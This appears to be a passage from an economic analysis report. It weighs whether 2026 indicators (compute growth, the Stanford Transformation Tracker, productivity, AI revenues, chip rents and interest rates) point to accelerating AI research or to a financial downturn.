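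Growth in computation may slow even without a downturn. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year of delay, which would push a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Training runs have also been getting 1.4 times as long each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to stop lengthening around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. A slowdown in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of a downturn. Chip sales showed no sign of a downturn when Epoch AI updated *AI scaling* in 2026. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

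### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Economists have also looked for acceleration in national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2015) considers whether computing and AI could push economic growth past a point after which it keeps speeding up. This depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, ever-cheaper computing can drive ever-faster growth. If it doesn't, the inputs that remain scarce limit growth, much as a shortage of experiments can limit AI research. Nordhaus proposed six tests and concluded, both in 2015 and in the version published in 2021, that a singularity was not near.

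On 10 June the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a public set of indicators of AI's economic effects. Its Transformation Tracker, which it explains in *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), uses three of Nordhaus's tests:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | In the Tracker? |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | No, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to get |
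| Productivity grows faster | Yes |
| A larger share of income goes to capital | Yes |
| Capital grows faster than output | No, because a singularity might eventually reverse this |
| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Yes |
| More productivity growth escapes official statistics | Not yet, because regular data are lacking |

The lab added measures of output, real interest rates, energy use and the share of spending that reaches capital through whole supply chains, for a total of twelve indicators. It compares each one with its own past in three steps:

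1. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how the series fluctuates around that trend.
2. It simulates many possible paths after 2019, in which the series fluctuates as before around its 2010 trend level.
3. It compares the actual average over the latest year with the simulated averages. A value at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence of transformation, one from the 80th to the 95th is mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th is contradictory. Anything else is neutral.

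On 1 July 2026, two indicators were strong, four mild and six neutral:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; labour productivity growth; total factor productivity growth; two supply-chain measures of capital's share; energy consumption |

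Six of the twelve series reached "mild" or "strong", whereas about 2.4 would have done so by chance if every series had fluctuated around its 2010 level. This is weaker evidence of transformation than it seems, because the lab deliberately chose a comparison with 2010 that counts any long-standing rise in favour of transformation. Both indicators rated "strong" were continuing upward trends from before 2019, and neither shows a recent break. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

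Some of the mild indicators may also reflect spending on AI more than what AI has achieved. Carpinelli and colleagues found that US investment in computing equipment and software grew at annual rates of 36%, 20% and 5% in the first three quarters of 2025. This investment raised demand before most of the new data centres had produced anything, although hardware imports reduced the effect on US output. Data centres add to computing equipment and electricity use whether or not they speed up research, and both indicators could weaken if investment fell.

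### Why economic statistics lag behind research

The Tracker is designed to measure effects on the economy instead of early signs. Faster research can change output or productivity only after it produces a better model, a company releases that model, and other firms put it to use. The one-year average adds a further delay because, three months after a sudden jump, it includes only a quarter of the change. METR dates Anthropic's faster progress to October 2025, so its effects could hardly have shown up in the July 2026 figures.

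Productivity is especially misleading around a recession. Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a day. Demand falls to 95 units, but the firm keeps all its workers because it expects a quick recovery, so output per worker falls to 0.95. When demand doesn't recover, the firm cuts its staff to 90. Output per worker rises to 1.06, up 11% from the low point, without any new technology.

CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that something similar explains recent US figures. Output per hour grew about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4% a year since 2022. Output has grown at nearly the same rate in both periods, but hours worked have grown much more slowly since 2022. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, and growth in hours later slowed most sharply in the industries that had done this most. None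 of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries would have this slowdown in hours.

Comparing output with hours worked helps distinguish between explanations for a rise in productivity. In the technology boom of 1995 to 2000, output grew about 5% a year, compared with a norm of 3%, and productivity rose with it. After the recessions of 2001 and 2009, productivity jumped mainly because hours fell faster than output. CSIS thinks the present resembles 2009.

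Automation could also let firms produce the same amount with fewer hours of work, so this pattern alone doesn't exclude AI. CSIS adds that capital growth also slowed, which is hard to reconcile with heavy investment in labour-saving technology. Its industry data are good evidence that AI did not cause the earlier rise in productivity, but they end in 2024, before coding agents became powerful, so they can't show AI's current effect on productivity.

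### Falling shares and faster research in autumn 2026

AI shares fell on 8 October after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than investors had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled. The same day, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

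A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years and how much they will pay for those profits now. It can fall because borrowing becomes more expensive or competition reduces profits, even if the technology improves faster than expected. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes two precedents. American railway companies borrowed too much, many went bankrupt, and a financial panic followed in 1873. Internet shares collapsed after the late 1990s. Both technologies still became essential to the economy.

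OpenAI's sales are similarly hard to interpret. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. It had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, links the slowdown to the company's newest model. A disappointing model is some evidence about research at OpenAI, but sales also depend on prices and rival products.

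Revenue growth can also slow while use grows quickly. Customers paid for 79% more tokens (the pieces of text that models process) in November than in October, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). But the average price fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%, after growing 40% the month before. The lower price could come from more efficient software, fiercer competition or customers moving to cheaper models. Of these, only more efficient software would be a sign of research progress.

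One company's revenue is also a poor guide to the industry. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a record share sale in November, while OpenAI reportedly struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, so money was not scarce for every company.

Industry totals can also mislead in the other direction, by growing faster when no company's growth rate has risen. In the spring, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose. If one company starts with revenue of 9 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold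 in the third.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that bonds issued for AI by the largest cloud companies will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from financially sound companies. If lenders withdrew, these companies would have to pay for more of their data centres from profits or build fewer.

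The warning was about a risk, though, and the Bank of England found that global growth had been resilient so far, partly because of AI investment. Share prices fell in autumn 2026, but there was not yet a general downturn. Computation lags funding, so the fall can't have hidden much acceleration in the models that companies had already trained. It matters mainly for how fast computation will grow in 2027 and 2028.

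### What computation prices reveal

Chip rental prices are more directly tied to research than share prices are, because AI companies compete for the chips they need for research. Todd argues that the rental price should move towards the value of the work an additional chip makes possible. In the spring, renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $2 an hour. Todd thinks the price could approach a typical American office wage, about $50 an hour, if AI systems could fully replace remote workers.

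Computation normally gets about 30% cheaper each year as chips improve. Todd found that its price had instead risen 30% in four months, to about 46% above where the usual decline would have taken it. Chip rents were still rising in the autumn. In the week to 28 November, rents for the H100 and H200 rose. The newer B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

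Shares in chip companies lost about a quarter of their value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Investors had become less confident about future profits, but customers still wanted existing chips. Rents did not fall, as they probably would have if demand for computation had already collapsed.

High chip rents don't show who wants the chips or why, and the jump in paid token use suggests that much of the demand comes from ordinary customers. A credit squeeze could even raise rents, if lenders stopped funding new data centres while customers kept using more AI. An acceleration in research might also reduce the computation each task needs by making models more efficient, although cheaper tasks tend to attract more use.

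The data are also poor. In mid-October, the H100 price was $2.74 an hour in an index of actual rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53 across only 36 listings, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised price was 29% higher, so switching from actual rentals to advertised prices could create an apparent rise almost as large as the one Todd found.

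### Do interest rates reveal expectations about AI?

Interest rates could show whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer in future, or who fear extinction, have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) therefore argues that either expectation should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation.

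*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found that interest rates on long-term US government bonds fell rather than rose around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Rates fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was larger than chance would explain in several tests, including one that compared the release dates with random dates in the same year. It was concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner.

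In a simple model, a fall of this size means that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for news of faster AI progress to lower these expectations, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. The gains from AI might go mainly to shareholders, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more. Wealthy people might save much of what they gain. AI might also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

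The results also depend on which releases are studied. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 models, including 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Interest rates fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about the same amount around the open ones, so the combined effect was close to zero. Björkegren found no clear difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back. Investors may care more about who will profit from AI than about how quickly it improves.

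Theory no longer gives a clear prediction either. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that compete for future AI labour by building up wealth, and interest rates rise before the technology arrives. In a later model by the economist Caleb Maresca, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, the return on safe assets instead falls almost to zero even as economic growth rises from 2% to 11%.

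Other forces were also moving interest rates in autumn 2026. Government bond yields were near their highest level in two decades in several advanced economies, and the Bank of England attributes the rise partly to energy prices, expected central bank decisions and worries about government debt. It also says AI investment may be raising real interest rates by increasing the demand for capital. That effect comes from building data centres and would occur even if the data centres contributed nothing to research. The Tracker's "mild" rating for real interest rates is therefore very weak evidence of faster research.

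### Expected signs under four conditions

The table compares acceleration in AI research with a downturn that reduces funding for AI. "Neither" means research and the economy continue much as before. A question mark means the indicator could move in either direction.

| Indicator | Acceleration alone | Downturn alone | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress at fixed computation | Faster | Slower, after a delay | ? Faster if AI's help outweighs the loss of experiments | Steady |
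| Rent for a given chip | Up | ? Down if demand falls first, up if supply does | ? | Down about 30% a year |
| Research staff | ? Up while AI makes people more valuable, down once it replaces them | Down | ? Probably down, but for unclear reasons | Usual growth |
| AI revenue | ? Up with better models, unless price cuts cancel the gain | Slower growth or a fall | ? | Usual growth |
| Output per hour | Little change at first, up later | ? Down at first, then up as firms shed staff | ? | Near its average growth |
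| Real interest rates | ? Theories disagree | ? Usually down, but up if energy prices or government debt caused the downturn | ? | Steady |

Software progress at fixed computation is the best indicator for distinguishing research acceleration from the effects of a downturn, because a downturn alone would not speed it up. Its main weakness is that an investment boom can speed it up by funding more experiments. Analysts should therefore compare it with the growth of computation for experiments, which only AI companies can measure well.

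If software progress sped up while the computation used for experiments grew more slowly, more spending on experiments couldn't be the cause. The most likely explanations would be AI's help and new methods that people devised, and records of who did the work could help distinguish the two. A funding squeeze in 2027 would make acceleration harder to see in total progress, but any acceleration that remained would be easier to attribute to AI.
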